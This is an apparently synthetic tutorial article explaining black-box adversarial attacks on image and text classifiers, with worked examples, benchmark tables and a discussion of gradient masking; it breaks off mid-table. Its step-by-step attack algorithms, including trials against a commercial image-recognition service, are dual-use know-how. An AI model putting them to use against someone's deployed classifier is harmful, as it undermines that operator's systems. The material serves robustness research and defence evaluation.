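# Black-box adversarial attacks on image and text classifiers: the Boundary Attack, PWWS and TextBugger

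## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still give it the original label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case, in which an image-recognition network labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon after changes too faint for a viewer to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of the field from the US standards agency NIST, traces the idea back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It dates the surge of interest to 2013, when two groups independently found that they could compute such changes from a model's gradients.

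Computing a model's gradients requires access to its internals. Most people who might want to fool a commercial classifier can only send it inputs and read its outputs. An attack that works under this restriction is called a black-box attack. The Boundary Attack (2017) targets image classifiers. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency, 2019) and TextBugger (2018) target text classifiers. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, while TextBugger uses misspellings and near-synonyms. All three are described as black-box attacks, but they don't all need the same kind of output from the model.

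### Scores, labels and errors

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. It uses these numbers to compute a confidence score for each class. Neural networks usually finish with a function called softmax, which converts the raw outputs (the logits) into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A film review that gets 0.72 for "negative" and 0.28 for "positive" is therefore labelled "negative".

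Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that these scores are very often not probabilities, although people often read them that way. A score of 0.97 therefore does not guarantee that the classifier is right 97 times in 100. This matters little to an attacker, who only needs the score to change when the input changes.

The same review uses a picture of a bagel to illustrate an attacker's two possible goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered picture any label other than "bagel". In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance, such as "piano", and succeeds only if the classifier gives that label. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones when there are a thousand classes. The goals are the same when there are only two classes, as in most sentiment analysis,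 because there is only one wrong label.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that it turns into errors. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack makes it get 45 of those wrong, the success rate is 50% and accuracy drops from 90% to 45%. Some papers report the success rate and others report the accuracy after the attack.

### How large is a change?

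A success rate means little without a limit on the perturbation, which is the difference between the original input and the changed one. With no limit, anyone can make a classifier miss a bagel by pasting a picture of something else over it.

For images the limit is nearly always a distance. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the change at each pixel, add up the squares, take the root. The L-infinity distance is the largest change at any single pixel. Take a grey image of four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and change it in two ways:

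| Changed image | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7): every pixel moves by 0.1 | √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8): one pixel moves by 0.2 | √(0.2²) = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The L2 distance is the same for both, but an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the first. The two measures differ much more at realistic image sizes. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers, and changing each by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 but an L2 distance of about 5.2.

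Papers also measure distance on different scales. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use pixel values from 0 to 1. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), who introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, report the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values, which would be 0.01 for both of the images above. Distances from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the units. None of these distances directly measures whether a person would notice the change, which is what really matters, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly.

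Text needs other measures. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacks a film review that contains the sentence "The script is really weak". Suppose one attacker splits the last word into "wea k" and another replaces it with "feeble". Both change one word in five, or 20%. Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It is 1 for the split word and 5 for the synonym, though many readers would find the synonym less conspicuous.

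Sentence similarity is meant to correct for this. A separate neural network, the sentence encoder, turns each version of the text into a vector. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. TextBugger discards any altered text whose similarity to the original is below 0.8. The score is still only one model's estimate of how close the two meanings are, so it can't replace asking readers whether the meaning has changed.

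### Four kinds of access

There are two common ways to sort attacks. NIST's taxonomy sorts them by what the attacker knows about the system: everything (white-box), next to nothing (black-box), or something in between (grey-box). Brendel and colleagues sort them by what information the attack uses, which is more helpful here because it distinguishes between attacks that are all called "black-box".

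| What the attacker uses | What one query returns | For the film review above |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Scores, label, and a slope for every number in the input | 0.72 / 0.28, "negative", plus thousands of slopes |
| Scores | One confidence score per class | 0.72 / 0.28 |
| Labels only | The predicted label | "negative" |
| A substitute model | All of the above, but from the substitute and not from the target | Whatever the attacker's own model computes |

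A query is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns. Attacks that use the model's scores are called score-based or soft-label attacks, and those that use only its labels are called decision-based or hard-label attacks.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to create an adversarial example, and sends that example to the real target. This often works because separately trained models tend to share mistakes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker sends synthetic inputs to the target and trains the substitute on the labels it returns. Vassilev and colleagues classify this under score-based queries, although it needs only labels. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to classifiers of any type and cut the number of queries. Brendel and colleagues objected that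 the synthetic-data version had worked on simple images such as handwritten digits, but nobody had yet shown that it scaled to natural photographs.

The Boundary Attack needs only the classifier's labels, while PWWS and the black-box version of TextBugger need its scores. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves back towards the original, and the attacker uses the label after each step to check whether that step went too far.

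Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.90 for "negative", and replacing one word lowers the score to 0.83. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the word matters, and can rank every word in the review by repeating the test. If the attacker sees only labels, the result is "negative" both times and reveals almost nothing. PWWS and TextBugger both choose their changes by subtracting one score from another. With only labels, nearly all of those differences would be zero and the ranking would fail. Li, Ji and colleagues describe their black-box attacker as receiving "the prediction or confidence scores", but the algorithm they give needs the scores.

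A "black-box" attacker may see the model's scores or only its final label, and you can't infer much about one kind of access from a success rate obtained with the other. Whoever runs the service decides which kind a real attacker gets. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that real applications rarely expose scores. A year later, the TextBugger experiments targeted ten sentiment-analysis systems, most of them commercial services. One of these, ParallelDots, returned separate confidence values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some industrial systems withhold scores on purpose, because of privacy regulation and limited resources on mobile devices. Withholding scores would stop PWWS and TextBugger as published, but not the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label.

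### What a gradient gives the attacker

Three white-box attacks recur throughout this literature. Researchers use them as the standard that black-box attacks have to match, and develop detectors on the examples they produce. All three attacks use the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient has one entry for each number in the input, which shows how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases.

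The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It moves every input value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

For the panda, ε was 0.007. A step this small works because the changes add up. If a model's score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, the step shifts the score by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity distance stays at ε. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, a step of 0.007 moves the score by 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, so the attacker benefits from knowing the signs of all the weights.

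Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. After each step it moves the image back to the nearest point within the allowed distance of the original, and it can restart from several random points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

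The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the permitted distance and make the loss as bad as possible within it, whereas Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation δ that produces the label they want. They minimise

$$\lVert\delta\rVert + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where *f* falls to zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the target label, and a binary search finds a suitable weight *c*. The attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had earlier appeared to cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%.

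Defensive distillation did not remove adversarial examples. Brendel and colleagues class it among the defences that mask gradients, which make the gradients useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist near the original inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 were found soon afterwards to depend on gradient masking. Attacks that don't use gradients are somewhat protected from being misled by masking, which is a reason to study label-only attacks even for people who have full access to their own models.

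### Why gradients do not carry over to words

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a similarly small change to a word, because there is no word partway between "weak" and "feeble". Text classifiers turn each word into a vector, and an attacker could use the gradient with respect to that vector to take an FGSM step from "weak", but the resulting point would not correspond to any word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng et al., 2019), which introduced PWWS, gives this as the reason image attacks do not transfer directly to text. Rounding to the nearest real word is also risky. In some vector tables the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better", since the two words appear in similar sentences, and that swap would change the correct label along with the predicted one.

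Li, Ji and colleagues tried the rounding approach with full access to three kinds of model, using FGSM followed by a nearest-word search. It succeeded on 25% to 41% of texts, depending on the model and dataset. The white-box version of TextBugger, which uses gradients only to choose which words to alter and then tests actual replacements, succeeded on 80% to 95%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because TextBugger could also misspell words.

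Ren and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because both methods drew on the same dictionary of synonyms. Choosing replacements by gradient cut a network's accuracy on film reviews from 86.55% to 37.43%. Going through each review in word order and picking each synonym by its measured effect on the score cut accuracy to 10.00% and changed fewer words. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, and replacing a word with a synonym is a much larger change. With text, an attacker who can only read scores may therefore do better than one who relies on gradients, even though the second has far more access.

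### Detectors and their two error rates

One defense is to keep the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a test that flags suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the label. A detector is described by its detection rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 images a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal images, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged images are attacks. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag inputs whose scores fall beyond a threshold. The operator can move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more attacks. A detector that flags every input has a detection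 rate of 100%, so a detection rate is close to meaningless without the false positive rate.

Another weakness of the detection rate is that it depends on the attacks in the test. If 90 of those 100 images had come from PGD and 10 from the Boundary Attack, the detector could have caught all the PGD images and missed all the others, and its detection rate would still have been 90%. An attacker who knows about the detector can also design an attack to evade it, which is called an adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods, and they judge detecting adversarial examples to be about as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

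## The Boundary Attack: searching with class labels alone

An attacker who sees only class labels learns almost nothing from small changes to a photograph. One crude approach is to pick a random direction and move along it until the label changes. Brendel and colleagues point out that this produces very visible perturbations, orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient-based attacks.

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image in small, random steps. The attacker undoes any step that makes the classifier right again. The image soon comes close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, and then moves randomly along that boundary towards the original.

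The Boundary Attack was the first effective label-only attack for deep networks and natural photographs. Brendel and colleagues cite label-only attacks from 2004 onwards, but these worked only on linear classifiers and a few related types. *GuidedRay* (2026), which presents a newer attack of the same kind, therefore slightly overstates the case when it credits the Boundary Attack with introducing the label-only setting.

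### How one step works

Call the original image *o*, the current misclassified image *õ*, and the L2 distance between them *d*(*o*, *õ*). (The algorithm box in the paper defines *d* as the squared distance, but the conditions below need the plain distance, so *d* means that here.)

An untargeted attack starts from an image with random pixel values between 0 and 255, and the attacker draws a new one if the classifier gives it the original's label. A targeted attack starts from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. The noise image becomes an adversarial example only once the search has brought it close enough to the original for a person to see a bagel in it. Foolbox, an attack library that includes the reference implementation, starts a little closer to the original by default, by blending noise into it until the label changes.

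Each step adds a random perturbation η to the current image. Ideally η meets two conditions:

$$\lVert\eta\rVert_2 = \delta \cdot d(o, \tilde{o})$$

$$d(o, \tilde{o}) - d(o, \tilde{o}+\eta) = \varepsilon \cdot d(o, \tilde{o})$$

The first condition sets the length of the move to a fraction δ of the current distance to the original image. The second requires the move to reduce that distance by a fraction ε (unrelated to the ε in FGSM). Because both are fractions of the current distance, the steps get shorter as the image approaches the original. The new pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255.

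Drawing random perturbations that meet all of these conditions exactly is difficult, so Brendel and colleagues approximate them:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every pixel value. Scale the resulting noise to length δ·*d* and clip any pixel that would leave the permitted range.
2. Project the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. The image has now moved sideways and is exactly as far from the original as before. Query the classifier.
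3. If the label is still wrong, move straight towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance, and query again.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one and draw new noise.

The attack needs a separate inward move because random noise almost never points towards the original. In a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a random direction typically has only about 0.2% of its length along the line to the original, and half the time that part points away from it. Normally distributed noise also has no preferred direction, so the sideways moves explore all directions equally.

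This is a form of rejection sampling, which draws candidates from a simple distribution and discards those that fail a test. The test can be almost anything, since the attacker needs only a yes-or-no answer and one starting input that passes. Brendel and colleagues mention requiring that an image's true class drop out of the classifier's top few guesses or, for speech recognition, using the rate of wrongly transcribed words.

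### Two steps by hand

A two-dimensional example shows how much information the label provides. Let the original be the point (0, 0), and suppose the classifier misclassifies every point with *x* greater than 1. The decision boundary is then the vertical line *x* = 1, and the closest adversarial example lies just past (1, 0), at a distance of about 1 from the original. The attack starts at (3, 4), which is 5 away from the original, with δ and ε both set to 0.1.

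In the plane the sphere is a circle, and there are only two sideways directions. Suppose the random draw picks the one that leads towards the *x*-axis. The move has length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and goes from (3, 4) to (3.4, 3.7). That point is 5.02 from the original, so the projection pulls it back to (3.38, 3.68), on the circle of radius 5. The label is still wrong because 3.38 is greater than 1. The inward move multiplies both coordinates by 0.9 and gives (3.04, 3.31), where the label is also wrong, so the attacker keeps the step.

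Suppose the second draw picks the opposite direction, away from (1, 0). The distance is 4.5, so the sideways move has length 0.45. After the projection, the point is (2.70, 3.60), and the inward move takes it to (2.43, 3.24).

| | Position | Distance from the original | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4) | 5 | wrong |
| Step 1, sideways | (3.38, 3.68) | 5 | wrong |
| Step 1, inwards | (3.04, 3.31) | 4.5 | wrong |
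| Step 2, sideways | (2.70, 3.60) | 4.5 | wrong |
| Step 2, inwards | (2.43, 3.24) | 4.05 | wrong |

The second sideways move has exactly cancelled the first, so the point, (2.43, 3.24), is back on the straight line from the original through (3, 4). The attacker still keeps it, because the label is wrong. If the second draw had gone towards the *x*-axis again, the step would have ended at (3.02, 2.69), also at distance 4.05 and with the wrong label. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell that this second outcome is better. Starting from (3.02, 2.69) and moving straight towards the original, the attacker would reach the boundary at a distance of 1.34 from the original, compared with 1.67 when starting from (2.43, 3.24).

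(The whole of step 1 moved the point by 0.69, when the first condition asks for 0.5. Brendel and colleagues say that the condition holds approximately for inputs with many dimensions and small δ and ε, and a plane with steps of 10% is neither.)

The label helps steer the search only near the boundary, because farther away the attacker accepts good and bad directions alike. For example, from the point (1.05, 1.40), at distance 1.75, a sideways move away from the *x*-axis leads to (0.91, 1.50). The classifier is correct at that point, so the attacker rejects the move. The opposite move leads to (1.18, 1.29), and the inward move from there ends at (1.07, 1.16), where the label is still wrong.

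### Choosing the step sizes

The attacker adjusts δ and ε as the search goes on, according to how often recent moves succeeded.

The attacker aims for about 50% of the sideways moves to succeed. Suppose the current image lies on the boundary and the boundary is flat nearby. Then every sideways direction that leads into the misclassified region has an opposite that leads out of it, and random noise is equally likely to produce either. In the example, exactly one of the two directions from (1.05, 1.40) worked. If far fewer than half of the moves succeed, they are long enough for the curvature of the boundary to matter, so the attacker reduces δ. If about half or more succeed, the moves can be longer, so the attacker increases δ.

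The attacker also tracks how often the inward move succeeds and reduces ε when it fails too often. The geometry does not imply a natural target for this success rate, but the paper gives 25% as an example of a threshold for the complete step. ARES, another attack library, contains code meant to lengthen the steps when more than 50% of recent attempts succeed and shorten them when fewer than 20% do. In Foolbox, both step sizes start at 0.01, and each adjustment multiplies or divides them by 1.5.

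The attack has converged when ε approaches zero, because ε is limited by how far the image can move inward before it crosses the boundary. Suppose the search in the plane has reached (1.05, 0). An inward move of 10% would end at (0.945, 0), where the classifier is right, and only moves of less than about 4.8% can succeed. At (1.001, 0), the limit is about 0.1%. A tiny ε therefore means that the current image is almost on the boundary and that sideways moves no longer make room for a larger inward move. Foolbox stops when ε falls below one ten-millionth or after 25,000 steps, whichever comes first.

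The attack can converge without finding the nearest adversarial example, because a closer one may lie on a different stretch of the boundary. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image and describe the results as very stable, but the runs ended in two different places. Five found perturbations about 1.5 times as large as those found by the other five. Running the search more than once therefore gives an attacker a better chance of finding the smallest perturbation.

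### How close the attack gets

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on the standard image collections MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet. On ImageNet, they attacked the widely used networks VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

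"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks" compares the Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks: FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats. The table gives the median squared L2 distance between the original and adversarial images, divided by the number of values in the image, so smaller numbers mean a more successful attack.

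| Untargeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

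The Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner everywhere except on MNIST. Compared with DeepFool, it found smaller perturbations on MNIST and slightly smaller ones on CIFAR-10, but DeepFool's were the smallest on all three ImageNet networks. The reported figures are squared distances, so they exaggerate the gaps. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's figure is about 50% higher than DeepFool's, but the distance itself is only about 24% greater.

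I would not conclude from this that labels are as good as gradients.

Brendel and colleagues left the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings, and tuning it to each network might have produced smaller perturbations. The table also leaves out how much computation each attack needs, and the Boundary Attack needs more because it sees only class labels.

In targeted attacks Carlini-Wagner kept a lead on all three networks in the test:

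| Targeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

Measured by plain distance, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were 5% to 32% larger. The attack's goal made a bigger difference, since forcing a particular wrong label on VGG-19 took a perturbation nearly six times as large as forcing any wrong label.

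### What it costs

A neural network's forward pass computes scores from an input, and its backward pass computes the gradient of the loss. An attacker who queries somebody else's classifier gets the result of a forward pass but cannot request a backward pass.

Brendel and colleagues counted both kinds for attacks on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
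|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

At ten queries a second, 1.2 million queries would take about 33 hours for a single image. The attack would be expensive on a service that charges per query, and the operator might well notice so many nearly identical images from one customer. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) names low query efficiency as the Boundary Attack's weakness, and later label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump need far fewer queries.

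The figure of 1.2 million is for running the search until it converges, but most of the visible change disappears long before that. Brendel and colleagues show the progress of one untargeted attack. The last column below converts their squared differences into a typical change per value (the root mean square), on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Queries so far | Mean squared difference | Typical change, in brightness levels |
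|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 95 |
| 1,053 | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 23 |
| 1,828 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 |
| 4,513 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 |
| 8,272 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 |
| 42,213 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 |

After about 8,000 queries, the typical change is under two brightness levels out of 255, which few people would notice in a photograph. The remaining queries make very little visible difference. Their result may also be lost in practice, because an ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels, so saving the picture would round away much of a change of 0.3 levels. These later queries are useful mainly to a researcher who wants to measure how close the boundary is.

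Targeted attacks work similarly. In one example, the search started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After around 10,000 queries, people would clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

### Trials on a commercial service

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models run by Clarifai, a company that offers image recognition over the internet. One model recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores with the names it found, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They chose pictures in which the logo or face was clearly visible, cropped them, reduced them to 100 by 100 pixels, and checked that Clarifai identified them correctly. The attack succeeded if the model gave a different name, or none, for the altered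 picture.

These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For some pictures, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the attack found perturbations with a mean squared difference of around 10⁻⁷, about as small as in the laboratory tests. For most, the difference was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which is at least 10,000 times larger in squared terms and 100 times larger in plain distance. Brendel and colleagues say that some pictures have slightly noticeable noise but most are close to indistinguishable from the originals. On the brightness scale used above, this range means typical changes of about 8 to 25 levels, and the upper end should be easy to see.

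The trials show that the attack can work on a system whose design and training data the attacker doesn't know. They give little evidence of how often it works, because the paper shows only five hand-picked examples for each model and reports no success rate. In four of the five brand examples the model returned "No Logo", and in the other it named a different company. Making a classifier miss a logo is easier than making it identify a particular different one.

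### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

The Boundary Attack needs many queries, but gradient masking doesn't stop it. Wiyatno and colleagues note that masking can arise when gradients shrink to zero, when random operations obscure them, or when the network contains steps that have no exact gradient. Gradient-based attacks then fail, which makes the network look robust.

Defensive distillation is the standard example. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations* (2015). It relies on a version of softmax with an extra number *T*, called the temperature:

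$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* stands for the logits. A high temperature brings the scores closer together, and a low one pushes them towards 0 and 1. The defender first trains one network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100. The teacher's scores then become the labels for the training images, so a digit might be labelled 80% "7" and 20% "1" instead of just "7". The defender trains a second network of the same design on these labels at the same temperature, then deploys this distilled network with the temperature set back to 1.

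That last change hides the gradients. During training, softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the network is in use, softmax no longer divides these large logits by 100, so the scores end up almost exactly at 0 and 1.

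If a two-class classifier's logits differ by 5, the losing class gets a score of about 0.007. If distillation raises the difference to 500, that score falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores zero.

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, and the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the true class's score. In this two-class example, the loss changes with the logit difference at a rate equal to the losing class's score, which is 0.007 for the ordinary network and rounds to zero for the distilled one. The software multiplies this rate by further factors to get the gradient for each pixel, so the distilled network's pixel gradients are all zero. FGSM moves each pixel by ε times the sign of its gradient, so it leaves the distilled network's input unchanged.

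Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation reduced the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and attributed the defense's success to this reduction. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) added that FGSM succeeded on fewer than 1.5% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network at temperature 100. Both results could occur even if the network had adversarial examples all around its inputs, as long as the attack couldn't find them.

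Carlini and Wagner showed this by repairing a different gradient-based attack, which changes a few pixels at a time. The original attack succeeded 0.45% of the time against distillation. They divided the logits by *T* before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes, which raised the success rate to 96.4%. The repaired attack succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had given no protection against it. Dividing the logits did not fix FGSM, however, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Vanishing gradients account for FGSM's first failure but apparently not for all of its trouble with distilled networks.

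The Boundary Attack needs no repair. The predicted label depends only on which logit is largest, and multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change that. However extreme the scores become, the boundary stays where it was. Brendel and colleagues attacked ordinary and distilled networks and gave the Boundary Attack only the labels:

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
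|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks" describes the perturbations for distilled and undistilled networks as fairly similar in size. That is accurate for MNIST, where distillation increased the distance between the original and adversarial images by 8%. On CIFAR-10 the increase was about 52%, which is a real difference, though the typical change was still less than one brightness level. Distillation gave far less protection than FGSM's failure had suggested.

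A distilled network's scores would give an attack little information. Over most of the input space, the network returns scores of 1 and 0 both before and after a small change to the input, so the difference in scores is zero, just as it would be if the service returned only labels.

### Using gradient-free attacks as a check

This gives researchers a way to test for gradient masking. An attack with access to gradients has more information and should do better than one without. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore treats a gradient-free attack doing better than a white-box one as strong evidence of masking. It recommends comparing the two image by image as well as on average. It also recommends trying at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack, such as the Boundary Attack. Label-only attacks are much slower, but a defence is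 less likely to block them by accident.

Researchers still run this kind of check, often with attacks that use scores and need fewer queries. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from differences between scores, on kernel machines (classifiers that measure how similar an input is to stored examples) and a few neural networks. SPSA was the weaker attack on every type of model except Laplace RFC, and the paper concludes that Laplace RFC masks its gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applied the same reasoning to a new defence. A black-box attack called Square did less damage than three white-box attacks, as expected if the gradients are usable.

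Gradient masking still occurs. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work showing that TRADES, a well-established method of training robust networks, masks gradients under some settings. It also covers defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each input before classification. Their apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly.

A defence can pass the check and still be weak, because a gradient-free attack may do badly because of its own limitations. According to the 2019 guide, the gradient-free attacks of the time did poorly against classifiers that include random operations. Brendel and colleagues, however, had listed randomness among the obstacles that label-only attacks might overcome.

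A randomised classifier can mislead the Boundary Attack. Suppose the classifier labels an image correctly 99 times in 100. If the attack receives the one wrong label, it accepts the image as misclassified and continues from there. Over hundreds of thousands of queries this will happen often, and the search can drift far into the region where the classifier is nearly always right. The attacker can query each candidate several times and use the majority label, but that multiplies the number of queries, which is already the attack's main weakness.

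## Decision-based image attacks that need fewer queries

About half of the Boundary Attack's sideways moves fail by design, and after each failure the attacker only draws new noise. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) identify these discarded moves as one source of waste. A failed move carries information because, if the classifier is still right after a move in one direction, the misclassified region probably lies in the opposite direction.

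Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, so the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries for one image would have taken about 11 hours.

Most later attacks take one of two partly overlapping approaches. Some estimate a gradient from many labels. Others search for the direction from the original image in which the decision boundary is closest.

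### HopSkipJump: a gradient from labels

HopSkipJump is based on the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. This difference is positive where the classifier is wrong, negative where it is right and zero on the boundary. An attacker who sees only labels learns the sign of the difference but not its size. At the boundary, HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the difference's gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the misclassified region.

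Each round of an untargeted attack has three parts:

1. **Binary search.** The attacker queries the image halfway between the current misclassified image and the original. If the label is wrong, the halfway image replaces the misclassified one. If it is correct, the halfway image replaces the original as the other end of the search. Each query halves the gap, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs about 26 queries at the recommended precision. The search ends just on the misclassified side.
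2. **Estimate.** The attacker draws *B* random directions *u* of length 1, moves a tiny distance δ along each one from the boundary image *x*, and queries the result. The value φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The estimate is the average of the directions, each multiplied by its φ:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

3. **Step.** The attacker moves along the estimate. In round *t*, the first step to try is the distance to the original divided by √*t*. The attacker halves it until the label is wrong, and the next binary search then brings the image back to the boundary.

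The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows the effect. The original is at (0, 0), the classifier is wrong wherever *x* is greater than 1, and the attack starts at (3, 4). The binary search leads to (1, 1.33), which is 1.67 from the original. Suppose the attacker then draws these four directions:

| Direction | Label | φ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | wrong | +1 | (0.60, 0.80) |
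| (0.80, −0.60) | wrong | +1 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| (−0.28, 0.96) | correct | −1 | (0.28, −0.96) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | correct | −1 | (0.96, 0.28) |

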